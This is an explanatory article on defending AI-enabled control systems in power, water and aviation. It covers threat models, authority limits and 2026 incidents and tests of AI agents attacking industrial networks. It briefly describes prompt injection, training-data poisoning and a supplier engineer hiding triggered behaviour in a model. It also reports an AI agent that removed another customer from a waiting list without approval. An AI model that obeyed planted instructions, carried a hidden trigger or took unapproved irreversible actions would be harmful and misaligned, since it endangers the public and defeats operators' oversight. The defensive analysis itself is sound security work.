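# Protecting AI that controls critical infrastructure against deliberate attack

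## What an AI-run control system is, and how attack differs from failure

Power grids, waterworks, railways and air traffic services run on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or move physical equipment, as opposed to the office IT that handles email and payroll. Most OT follows rules that engineers wrote. In an AI-enabled control system, at least one component that informs or issues commands is a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data.

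Infrastructure operators have used learned models for years to make predictions and spot anomalies, according to a 2024 workshop report by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Generative AI is newer to the field, and it includes agents, which can take actions in response to a user's prompt. CSET compared its arrival to the period when operators connected their equipment to networks to run it remotely, which gave attackers a new way in.

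### The control loop

The basic unit of automatic control is a loop. In a tank that supplies a town with drinking water, for example, a sensor measures the water level. A controller, usually a small industrial computer, compares the reading with a target, works out a correction and sends a command to an actuator, in this case a pump. The pump changes the level, and the cycle repeats. A human operator watches the readings on a screen, sets the target and can take over by hand.

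A learned model can enter this loop at several points. It can interpret the readings, for instance by estimating whether the pump is wearing out. It can also suggest a new target to the operator, or replace the rule that turns readings into commands.

Each part of the loop acts on what it receives from the part before, so an attacker can do damage without touching the model. A controller with flawless logic will still overfill the tank if someone falsifies the sensor reading to show that the tank is half empty. An attacker could also change the target, block the command on its way to the pump, or alter the operator's screen so that a rising level looks normal.

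### The layers of an industrial site

A large site has many such loops, with supervisory computers above them and business systems above those. Engineers commonly describe this arrangement with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the model to show where AI fits. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with eight other security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

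| Purdue level | Typical equipment | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems (SCADA), operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
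| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems, historians (databases of past readings) | Maintenance predictions, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate IT | Workflow improvement with language models and agents, threat detection across IT and OT data |

The agencies list both established and potential uses, so the table doesn't measure current use, but it gives a fair idea of where each type of model fits. Most of the models at Levels 0 to 3 are predictive. Large language models are mostly used in the business layers, where they may work on data exported from the site's OT network. The outputs listed at Levels 2 and 3 are alerts, predictions and recommendations for people to act on. A model is inside the automatic part of the loop only at Level 1, where it classifies conditions, a much narrower task than planning what a plant should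 do.

The levels are less separate in practice than they look in a table. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. Even a device low in the hierarchy can therefore have an outside connection that bypasses every layer above it.

### What operators have deployed

The clearest current case in aviation is an advisory system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). On 10 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 of the centres that manage en-route traffic over the country. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, SMART predicts congestion by combining about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. FAA specialists in Washington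 analyse the output and send scheduling recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia. From there they go to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to adopt them. Air traffic controllers still separate aircraft. At the September launch, the FAA said that SMART does not control aircraft and that staff must review its recommendations, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*.

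The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights between 21 September and 10 November, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day, from a first deployment around three Washington-area airports, so the system's influence before the expansion was modest. The figure also leaves out the advice that reviewers rejected, so it is hard to tell how much of a check they provide.

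The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes SMART as a cloud-based planning layer that works alongside existing systems. The agency's contract announcement, *Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence* (2026), places it within a larger flow-management system that will become the core of the command centre and balance traffic demand against capacity. SMART is therefore part of the software the FAA will use to manage the flow of aircraft, but it does not steer them.

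The distinction came up in November, when a telecommunications failure stopped departures nationwide three days after SMART's expansion. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor, saying that it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reported that 24 House Democrats still asked the agency for proof of validation and for its plans to keep traffic moving if the software went down. The lack of a direct feed is a good reason to think that a technical fault in SMART would not spread by itself. It protects less against someone who corrupts SMART's advice, because people pass that advice to the facilities.

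Airlines use similar aids. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines were sceptical at first of the tool they now use. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) quotes the airline's Bret Peyton on the effort it took to convince them that the tool was only "a decision-making aid".

Electricity companies use AI mainly for forecasting and scheduling. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found utilities using it to rank maintenance jobs and predict demand. Inconsistent outputs and outputs that nobody could audit were holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why. This makes ordinary management harder, and makes it harder still to establish after an incident whether an attacker was involved.

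AI that only advises power companies can still strongly influence what they do. Two US utilities, NextEra and Santee Cooper, report gains of $20 million from dispatch optimisation (choosing which plants run and how hard) and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting (Larson, 2026, *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*). The companies can save that much only if they act on the AI's output. The US Energy Department wants AI to have a larger role in the control room, and its Genesis Mission is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

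There is less evidence of AI use in water systems. CISA and its partners list dams and wastewater plants among the systems that can hurt people, but they name no water utility that uses AI. Waterworks use the kind of programmable controllers shown at Level 1 of the table, so the same small models could run there. That Level 1 entry is also the main evidence here for AI that acts on a process without a person in between, but it does not identify a specific product or site.

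### From advice to action

An AI system can advise a person who makes the decision, act under supervision by issuing commands while a person watches and can step in, or act alone with nobody watching in real time. Its authority, meaning the set of actions it can cause without a further independent check, grows from each of these arrangements to the next. CISA and its partners similarly distinguish passive systems from active ones that directly influence control, and they urge caution with active systems because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

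Aviation has its own version of the scale. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which is also drafting rules for trustworthy AI, distinguishes four levels, which EASA (2026) set out in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities:

- **Level 0:** the AI gathers and analyses information automatically, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions.
- **Level 1:** the AI assists a person who is gathering information, analysing it or deciding.
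- **Level 2:** the AI makes decisions or takes actions automatically, under human oversight.
- **Level 3:** the AI may run operations with limited or no human intervention in real time.

SMART is an American system outside EASA's authority, but it would fit Level 1 based on the FAA's description. EASA expects most near-term uses to be incremental, with AI supporting operations and human decisions or finding patterns in large datasets.

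For security, the step from Level 1 to Level 2 deserves the most attention because it can reverse the effect of doing nothing. If the responsible person is distracted or absent, a system that only advises leaves the command unsent, while one that acts under supervision sends it unless somebody stops it.

Suppose a busy airport uses a learned system, the arrivals tool, to space out approaching aircraft. The tool reads radar, the positions that aircraft broadcast, and weather data. It recommends a speed for each aircraft to the air traffic controller, who accepts or rejects it and radios an instruction to the pilot. In the control loop, the radar, broadcasts and weather feeds are the sensors. The tool and the air traffic controller together act as the loop's controller, and the pilot and engines are the actuator.

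This is a Level 1 system. Suppose the supplier proposes an upgrade that sends the speeds directly to the aircraft. The upgraded tool is at Level 2 if an air traffic controller watches the messages and can cancel them, and at Level 3 if nobody does. The learned model could be the same in every version, but an attacker who corrupted its output would gain far more from the upgraded tool.

### Safety and security

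Safety is freedom from physical harm caused by the system, whatever the cause. Security is protection of the system against people who deliberately try to misuse it. CISA and its partners define security by the properties it preserves, such as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, but they also use "safety" only for freedom from physical harm.

A system can be safe or secure without being both. A water tank with too small an overflow pipe is unsafe even if no attacker can get near it. A well-built tank whose pump accepts commands from anyone with the factory password is insecure, but it may run for years without hurting anybody. The two aims can also conflict. Locking an account after five wrong passwords hinders an attacker who is guessing, but it also shuts out an operator who keeps mistyping during an emergency.

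CSET's workshop found that confusion between AI safety and AI security was a substantial obstacle to managing risk. Companies were often unsure how to apply the US standards institute's AI risk framework alongside its cybersecurity framework.

Confusing an attack with an ordinary failure can lead staff to make the wrong repair. CISA and its partners list model drift among the ordinary risks of AI in operational technology (OT). Drift occurs when a model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from its training data, for example after a plant changes its production process. A natural remedy is to retrain the model on recent readings. But an attacker who feeds in false readings can cause the same loss of accuracy, and retraining would then train the model on those false readings, so staff have to identify the cause first.

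### Why failure arithmetic does not carry over

Safety engineers reach very low failure rates by installing spares. Suppose that a system has two channels, either of which can do the job alone, and that each fails on average once in 100,000 hours, or about once in eleven years. The chance that a given channel fails in a given hour is then 1 in 100,000, or 10⁻⁵. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

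P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) = 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

or once in 10 billion hours, which is more than a million years. (This assumes that staff notice and repair a dead channel within the hour. Slower repairs make the figure worse.)

The multiplication is valid only because of the word "independent". The general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

where the last term is the chance that the second channel fails when the first already has. Even without an attacker that term is rarely as low as 10⁻⁵, since channels may share a power supply, a room or a maintenance crew. If just one failure in a hundred takes out both channels, they fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as the first sum suggested.

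An attacker can push the term close to 1. Suppose both channels run the same software and so contain the same flaw. An attacker who knows the flaw and can reach both channels can send each an input that triggers it, and both fail. The second channel, which made the system 100,000 times more reliable against independent faults, adds almost no protection against this attack.

The first term, P(A), is also hard to estimate for an attack. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a worn part from records, but the probability of an attack depends on whether somebody wants to try and is able to, and 100,000 hours without an incident may mean only that nobody has tried yet. An attacker can wait for the worst moment, such as a storm or an hour when one channel is down for maintenance, and can look for another route when the operator closes the first. Attacks also need not be scattered like random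 faults. If fifty substations use the same controller, one flaw exposes all fifty at once.

Channels that really differ help, because an attacker has to find two flaws and reach both. Estimating how much they help takes judgement about attackers, and can't be done by multiplying failure rates. Learned models make this harder to judge, because two models from different suppliers may have trained on much the same data and may read the same live feeds, which would make them less different than their separate suppliers suggest.

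A person who reviews an AI system's advice is also a second channel, so the same reasoning applies. Suppose, for illustration, that the arrivals tool makes 200 recommendations an hour, that one in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the air traffic controller misses one dangerous recommendation in 100. If the two kinds of error are independent, one recommendation in a million is both dangerous and accepted, or about one every 5,000 hours. Under the upgrade, if no person or other check reviewed the speeds, a dangerous speed would go out about every 50 hours.

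These figures are for accidental errors. If an attacker falsifies the positions that aircraft broadcast, and the same false positions reach both the tool and the air traffic controller's screen, the tool will recommend a speed that suits the false positions and the recommendation will look right to the controller. The chance that the controller misses the error then rises from one in 100 to near certainty. Comparing the broadcasts with radar, which measures an aircraft's position from the ground, could reveal the false positions, unless the attacker has falsified the radar data too.

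## Judging who might attack and what they can do

Failure records can't show how likely an attack is, so defenders usually decide which attacks to prepare for by using a threat model, a written statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can reach and what they know. A threat model doesn't produce a probability either, but it is mainly useful for putting assumptions in writing so that other people can check them. For example, a common assumption is that nobody outside the plant can reach a particular controller, which is wrong at any site where a contractor has set up remote access to it without telling the owner.

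### Working back from the worst outcome

It is easier to build a threat model by starting with the serious physical harm a site could cause and working back to possible attackers than by starting with a list of attackers, which could be extended indefinitely. A site can cause only a few kinds of serious physical harm, and its engineers usually know them already from safety studies.

In the drinking-water tank example, suppose the worst outcome is that the town runs dry. The pump would have to stay off for hours while people draw water, so the dangerous command is a prolonged "pump off". This could result from a false reading that the tank is full, a lowered target level, altered controller logic, a cut cable, or a learned model that underestimates the next day's demand and delays pumping. An attacker would have to cause at least one of these, so defenders have a short, specific list of places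 to protect.

This exercise also shows how much time the defenders have. If a full tank lasts the town six hours, staff have up to six hours to notice that the pump is off. Other processes allow minutes or less, which makes a safeguard that depends on somebody noticing much less useful.

Only then does it help to ask who could reach each place. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, consider opportunists, attackers with inside help, criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and state-sponsored groups. The threat model needs three facts about each:

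- **Goal:** what would satisfy the attacker. A criminal group may stop once it has locked the operator's screens and demanded a ransom. A state-sponsored group may want to stay hidden for years and do nothing until a crisis.
- **Access:** where the attacker can start, such as the internet, a supplier's network, a desk inside the plant, or a spot within radio range of a sensor.
- **Knowledge:** what the attacker understands about office IT, the make of controller, the physical process and, where there is one, the learned model.

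The finished document should also record which attacks the defenders have chosen not to guard against, and why. Otherwise a later reader can't tell whether an omission was deliberate.

### What MITRE ATLAS adds

It is easy to miss a route that an attacker could take, and published catalogues help to prevent this. The most widely used is ATT&CK, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. It lists techniques that attackers have used in real intrusions, grouped by what each one achieves. A separate version for industrial control systems also covers physical effects, such as operators losing control of a process.

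ATT&CK mostly describes attacks on conventional computers. MITRE's companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems, including poisoning (corrupting training data or a model before deployment), inputs altered to make a model give the wrong output, and prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads. An engineer who used only ATT&CK might protect the server that runs the tank's demand model but not check who can edit the model's training data. ATLAS covers that risk, but the engineer still has to trace the model's output to the pump to find out whether a wrong forecast would empty the tank.

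The two catalogues also reflect the difference between attackers using AI and attackers targeting it, which discussions of AI and infrastructure often blur. ATT&CK has an entry for attackers who obtain AI to help them, while ATLAS covers attacks on the AI itself. A water company with no AI still faces attackers who use it, and its defences are mostly ordinary ones such as patches, strong passwords and fewer connections to the internet. A company that lets a model influence its pumps needs those defences too, and also has to protect the model.

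### Attacks in 2026

In the documented attacks of 2026, attackers used AI as a weapon. On 19 August, the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency warned of an active threat to Siemens S7 controllers, a family of programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that run pumps, valves and machines. They reported in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were looking for poorly protected controllers on the internet, then using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, to read from and write to them. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings.

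The agencies judged that the attackers were probably scouting and testing so they could cause disruption later. Some of the targeted devices are safety controllers, which shut a process down before it becomes dangerous. The Triton attack on a petrochemical plant in 2017 also targeted safety controllers. The advisory reports no physical damage, and it doesn't give the number of victims or explain how the agencies established that AI had written the scripts. It is good evidence that attackers are using AI against industrial controllers, but it doesn't show how much the AI contributed.

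The advisory does not identify the attackers either. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, writes that dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions two weeks earlier, allegedly by Iranian attackers targeting PLCs. Greig thought the advisory appeared to describe an extension of that campaign beyond water, but the agencies did not make that link.

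On 24 November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, the first national count of such attacks. The report confirmed that attackers had used agents against companies and infrastructure operators in at least two sectors. The agents looked for weaknesses, chose tools, checked the results and planned the next step by themselves. They got in through weak or default passwords and known software flaws, and could switch to another known method when a defence stopped them.

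Two days later the centre's director, Florian Schütz, gave figures to the Swiss broadcaster SRF, as *Swiss cyber chief* (Constantin, 2026) reported. Attackers got into systems in four of the five confirmed cases. Three of the five targets were infrastructure operators, and two of those attacks succeeded. According to the original notice, every known attack had worked, and nobody has explained the difference. Schütz reported no major outages, and the notice refers to compromised IT systems, so there is no sign that an agent moved any equipment.

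The five cases are few compared with the 200 mandatory reports of attacks that Swiss infrastructure operators filed in the first half of 2026, according to the NCSC's *Hot topics* (2026). The same page includes a warning from 10 November, which doesn't mention AI, that attackers were still breaking into vulnerable cooling and refrigeration controls in Switzerland and elsewhere in Europe, partly because operators had not taken the recommended precautions. But all five cases reached the NCSC within days, and some victims were smaller companies that reported voluntarily, so other victims may have kept quiet or not known that an agent was responsible. The NCSC also found that the number of attack agents reachable online had almost doubled since October.

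Neither the US advisory nor the Swiss notice describes an attack on the AI inside a control system. Thapa and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical case in which a grid operator uses an AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks consistent with procedure. The operator, tired and under time pressure, accepts it. The scenario is plausible, and each step has a known counterpart in ordinary security.

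The public evidence is therefore too limited to show how common such attacks are. They may be rare because few learned models yet control equipment worth attacking. Victims may also have missed some attacks. One expert told Wilden that most utilities can't reconstruct what an AI system read or did. If so, they could easily mistake a manipulated forecast for an ordinary error.

### What AI models can do in tests

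Incident reports show what attackers did in the attacks that were detected. Tests can show what the models are able to do, though usually under conditions that favour the attacker.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The same version completed an attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

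These networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. Three successes in ten attempts are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had failed on Cooling Tower, but AISI noted that it got stuck in the IT sections, so the failure didn't necessarily show a lack of industrial skill.

A success rate of 30% may sound reassuring to a defender, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance, the chance of at least one success in five would be

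1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

or 83%. That assumes nobody notices the four attempts that might fail. An operator who detects the first one and closes the route can stop the sequence, and an undefended range leaves out exactly that possibility. AISI said it was adding active defences to its tests.

In October the consulting firm Booz Allen published more alarming results from a laboratory with physical equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They navigated unfamiliar systems, adapted when blocked, and moved equipment. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, which is a reason to want others to repeat the experiment. The laboratory was also isolated, and a working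 plant has staff who may notice that a valve has moved.

Researchers at the security company Forescout had more difficulty when they asked Claude to adapt an existing attack from one model of WAGO controller to another. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 1 September that the work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and ended with a device that no longer worked. On the same day, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported that Claude could help attackers develop strategies against controllers that water utilities use.

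How bad the Forescout result looks depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who only wanted to stop a pump would have succeeded for less than the price of a new laptop, but one who wanted to control it unnoticed would have failed, because a dead controller brings a technician to the site.

These results go out of date quickly. AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can handle, based on how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models completed 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November had been eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, doing so well on the longest tasks that the test could barely measure them. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2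 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built.

Most attackers don't have the best AI model when it first appears. Developers have restricted access to some of the strongest models, but AISI warned that access to such capabilities may spread over time. A defender whose equipment will be in service for 20 years should therefore expect ordinary criminals to gain the capabilities that the best models show in tests today, even if the date is uncertain.

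### Does an attacker still need to know the plant?

For decades, the obscurity of their equipment gave operators some protection. To attack a physical process, an attacker needed to understand it, know one manufacturer's communication protocols, and have time with real hardware, as *Real Package, Wrong Controller* (2026) describes. Few people met all three requirements. The experts Alspach (2026) interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* agree that the effort discouraged many hackers, and they think AI is now dramatically lowering the barrier. They add that the same models help defenders.

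The older view still has some merit. Industrial software libraries tend to work with one manufacturer's equipment, and *Real Package, Wrong Controller* describes AI-written scripts that look right but do nothing useful because they use a genuine library with a controller it doesn't fit. Forescout's dead controller is another sign that hardware details still matter. Knowing how to write to a controller's memory is also very different from knowing which value, held for how long, would empty a particular tank. *PLCBench*, a benchmark from August 2026, treats this last step as a separate problem and tests whether AI agents can turn access to a controller into sustained physical impact.

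But attackers can find much of the knowledge they lack on the site itself. The US agencies found attackers using their read access to controllers to study the places they might later disrupt. An AI agent that can read a plant's configuration and documents can learn much about the process without having worked there. Booz Allen's models also handled unfamiliar systems. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, told Greig that attackers who once lacked the expertise now mainly need time, and that the amount they need is shrinking.

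The expertise needed seems to have fallen a long way for crude attacks and less for precise ones. Stopping a pump or disabling a controller now takes little specialist knowledge if the attacker can reach the device. A carefully timed attack that defeats several safeguards and hides its effects from the operators probably still takes someone who understands the plant, with AI as a capable assistant. The evidence that precise attacks still need this expertise is weaker, because it rests partly on failures by models that newer ones have since surpassed. Defenders can reasonably expect precise attacks to be rarer, but they shouldn't count an attacker's ignorance as a safeguard.

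Access has remained a more reliable limit on what attackers can do. The Swiss agents used passwords and known flaws, and Schütz told SRF that agents "cannot get into a system" that has no flaw to exploit. Every real system has flaws, but a distant attacker has much less to exploit if a controller has no path from the internet, however good the attacker's model is. The NCSC now wants operators to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. That is hard in a plant that can't stop for maintenance whenever a patch appears, so keeping such equipment off the internet matters even more.

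### A threat model for the arrivals tool

The arrivals tool shows how this fits on one page. All its details and figures are illustrative.

**System and authority:** The tool recommends a speed for each approaching aircraft. An air traffic controller accepts or rejects it and radios the pilot.

**Worst outcome:** Two aircraft collide, or one loses control in the turbulent wake of another.

**Dangerous outputs:** A speed that closes the gap between two aircraft, or no warning when a gap is already closing.

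Suppose two aircraft are four nautical miles apart and must stay at least three apart. If the one behind is 30 knots faster, two minutes are available before the gap shrinks to the minimum.

| Attacker | Goal | Access | Knowledge | Worst plausible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Ransom | Office network of the airport or supplier | General IT | The tool goes down at a busy hour and staff space aircraft without it |
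| Vandal with a radio transmitter | Disruption, attention | Aircraft position broadcasts, from near the airport | How the broadcasts work | False positions lead to unsafe speeds until someone compares them with radar |
| Disgruntled engineer at the supplier | Revenge or money | Training data, model and updates | Detailed knowledge of the tool | Hidden behaviour in the model produces unsafe speeds in conditions the engineer has chosen |
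| State-sponsored group | Ability to disrupt flights in a crisis | Supplier's update system and position broadcasts | Detailed, after months of study | A corrupted model and false positions reinforce each other during bad weather |

**Main assumption:** No attacker can falsify both the radar data and the broadcasts in the same way at the same time.

**Not covered:** Attacks on the aircraft's own systems or on the radio link to the pilot.

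The vandal needs the least skill and no access to any computer network, so comparing aircraft broadcasts with radar should be one of the first defences. This would also help against interference with satellite navigation, which gives aircraft the positions they broadcast. The engineer is less likely to act but can get past almost all of the airport's defences, which is a reason to control who can change the model. The criminal group may be the most likely of the four to attack, and the worst it could do is tolerable only if air traffic controllers can still manage a busy hour without the tool.

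AI changes the knowledge column fastest, so it is worth reassessing each attacker with that entry set to "detailed". The vandal's row hardly changes, but the criminal group's gets much worse. With an agent that can find its way from the office network to the tool, as Booz Allen's models did in the laboratory, the group could alter recommendations as well as block them, and could threaten to do so. The row becomes tolerable again only if the office network has no route to the tool.

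A threat model also needs a date. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, it grows nearly sixfold in a year, so an annual review may be too slow. The threat model should also be updated as soon as the tool's authority changes. For example, the supplier's proposed upgrade would send speeds directly to the aircraft. Every attacker in the table would keep the same access and knowledge, but a dangerous speed would no longer need an air traffic controller's approval before it goes out. Instead, the controller would have two minutes to notice and cancel it.

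## Deciding how much the AI may do and what may reach it

The first choice for operators is whether to use a model at all. If they use one, they can choose which commands it could send if corrupted and which networks lead to it.

### Whether to use AI

CISA and its partners advise operators to check whether an established technology would meet the need before turning to a newer and more complex AI system. In the drinking-water tank, a float switch can start the pump when the level is low and stop it when it is high. The switch costs little and has no training data for an attacker to corrupt. A model that forecasts demand might save money by running the pump when electricity is cheap, but it needs hardware, software, network connections and people who can maintain it, and each connection is another route for an attacker.

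The agencies give a fictional example of a company that wants 30 days' warning before an industrial generator fails. The company writes down its targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The only risk in the example is that a wrong prediction leads staff to replace equipment too early. Considering only that risk is reasonable for ordinary errors, but an attacker might prefer to suppress a true warning so that a failing generator keeps running, so an assessment that covers security has to consider both risks.

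The agencies are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their main reason is reliability, since these models can generate plausible but false information.

EASA takes a more favourable view of AI in general. It says that some applications demonstrably improve safety, either by reducing existing risks or by allowing improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. Refusing AI can therefore leave aviation less safe. For example, if a model finds cracks in engine parts that inspectors miss, an airline that rejects the model will keep missing those cracks. EASA's view is consistent with the warning about language models, because many aviation applications use narrower models that support a person.

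An operator can often measure the accidents a model prevents, but has no comparable record of the attacks it might make possible. The operator can keep much of the benefit at less risk by letting the model add warnings while the existing alarms keep working. An attacker who corrupts the model can then hide its warnings, but the plant is still about as safe as it was without AI if staff have kept watching the older alarms. The attacker can also raise false warnings, which waste time and may teach staff to ignore real ones. Both attacks are usually less harmful than corrupting a model that can switch alarms off.

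### Setting the AI's authority

Once an operator has decided to use AI, the next job is to set its authority one action at a time. A single label such as "advisory" for the whole system tends to hide exceptions. The procedure has four steps:

1. List every action the AI can cause, including actions that people or other software carry out on its word without checking.
2. Rate the worst harm each action could do if an attacker chose its timing and size.
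3. Work out whether staff could reverse the action, and whether they would have time.
4. Give each action one of four permissions.

The permissions are:

- **Advise:** the AI shows its output to a person, who carries out any action through the ordinary controls. The AI has no means of sending a command.
- **Act with approval:** the AI prepares a command, and the system sends it only after a person confirms it.
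- **Act within limits:** the AI sends commands by itself, inside bounds that separate equipment enforces.
- **Never:** the AI has no part in the action and no connection through which it could cause it.

An AI that only advises and one that acts with approval can look the same to the person at the screen, but only the second has a connection for sending commands to the equipment. An attacker who gets past the confirmation step can use that connection.

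The time available is what remains after staff have noticed the problem, decided what to do and done it:

spare time = time until harm − (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

The authority to silence the alarm is as dangerous as the authority to stop the pump. Suppose the full tank lasts the town six hours, an alarm sounds when it is half empty, and staff need 15 minutes to understand the alarm and 90 minutes to drive out and start the pump by hand. Three hours of water remain when the alarm sounds, so staff have 75 minutes to spare. If an attacker has silenced the alarm and staff learn of the problem only when the tank is a quarter full, they have 90 minutes of water but need 105, so the town runs dry even though the pump is easy to restart.

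For a model that manages this tank, the results might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| Action | Worst result under an attacker's control | Can staff reverse it in time? | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast tomorrow's demand | Staff plan too little pumping | Yes, if they watch the level | Advise |
| Start or stop the pump while the tank is more than half full | Higher electricity bills, and wear from repeated starts | Yes | Act within limits, including a maximum number of starts per hour |
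| Keep the pump off below half full | The town runs dry | Only with a working alarm | Act with approval |
| Change the low-level alarm, or the limits on the model itself | Nobody notices until the water stops | No | Never |

Limits on the AI's actions have to cover their combined effect over a period, as well as each action separately. If each "pump off" command is limited to 30 minutes, an attacker can still keep the pump off for six hours by sending twelve in a row. Limits also have to cover the same command being given at many sites at once, because a power company can easily replace the output of one small generator but may struggle to replace that of fifty.

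The list should also separate actions that look similar. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. No attacker was involved, but the case shows that "manage the waiting list" is too broad an entry, because adding the user's name and deleting someone else's do different amounts of harm and need different permissions.

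Narrow authority can also make approval easier. EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification (evidence that the tool itself is reliable enough) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. It suggests that tools people rely on without such checks should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. They are among the clearest examples of failure in a system that had a lot of authority but relied on very little information, although both were accidents and the software involved had no learned model.

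The software, called MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. It was meant to do so when the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Boeing limited how far each MCAS activation could move the tail, and raised that limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees during development. But MCAS could activate again after the pilots had corrected it, so the limit did little to restrict the total movement. Boeing's redesign compares both sensors, allows only one activation per event, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome the system.

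An attacker who could falsify that one reading would have gained all of the software's authority without touching the software. This suggests an extra check for the authority table. For each action that could do serious harm, the operator should trace the command back to its inputs and count how many an attacker would have to falsify to trigger it. If one is enough, the operator should add an input that the attacker can't falsify in the same way or reduce the permission. Any increase in authority, such as the change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, is a reason to repeat the whole assessment.

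### Bounded deployment

Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment" as the default for high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions. In a bounded deployment, the operator deliberately restricts the AI system's authority, connectivity and "consequence radius", or how far the harm from a failure can spread.

The authority table covers only the first of these restrictions. Connectivity is what can reach the AI and what the AI can reach. A water company with 50 tanks might reduce the consequence radius by running a separate copy of the model for each district, with separate passwords and no link between the copies. An intruder in one district then could not stop every pump, though the copies would still share any flaw in the model.

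Thapa and colleagues list safeguards that include read-only access, approval steps, a simple fixed procedure to fall back on, and the ability to undo changes. They also suggest separating the software that advises from the software that acts, and increasing the AI's authority in stages. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advises organisations to deploy AI agents incrementally in its summary of guidance on them. Gradual deployment gives staff time to find ordinary errors, but it reveals less about how well the AI would withstand an attack, because an intruder may wait until the AI has enough authority to be worth hijacking.

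Most of these measures are familiar in engineering, and there are good reasons to expect them to work. But Thapa and colleagues list the design of bounded deployments for infrastructure as an open research problem, so an operator can't yet buy a proven standard design. Restoring old settings also may not reverse the physical effects of a change. Software can reset a pump in a second, for example, but it can't return water that has already left the tank.

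### Building the network around the decision

An authority table doesn't restrict the AI unless something enforces it. If the table forbids access to the alarm controller but the model's server can still reach it, an attacker who takes over the server can reach it too.

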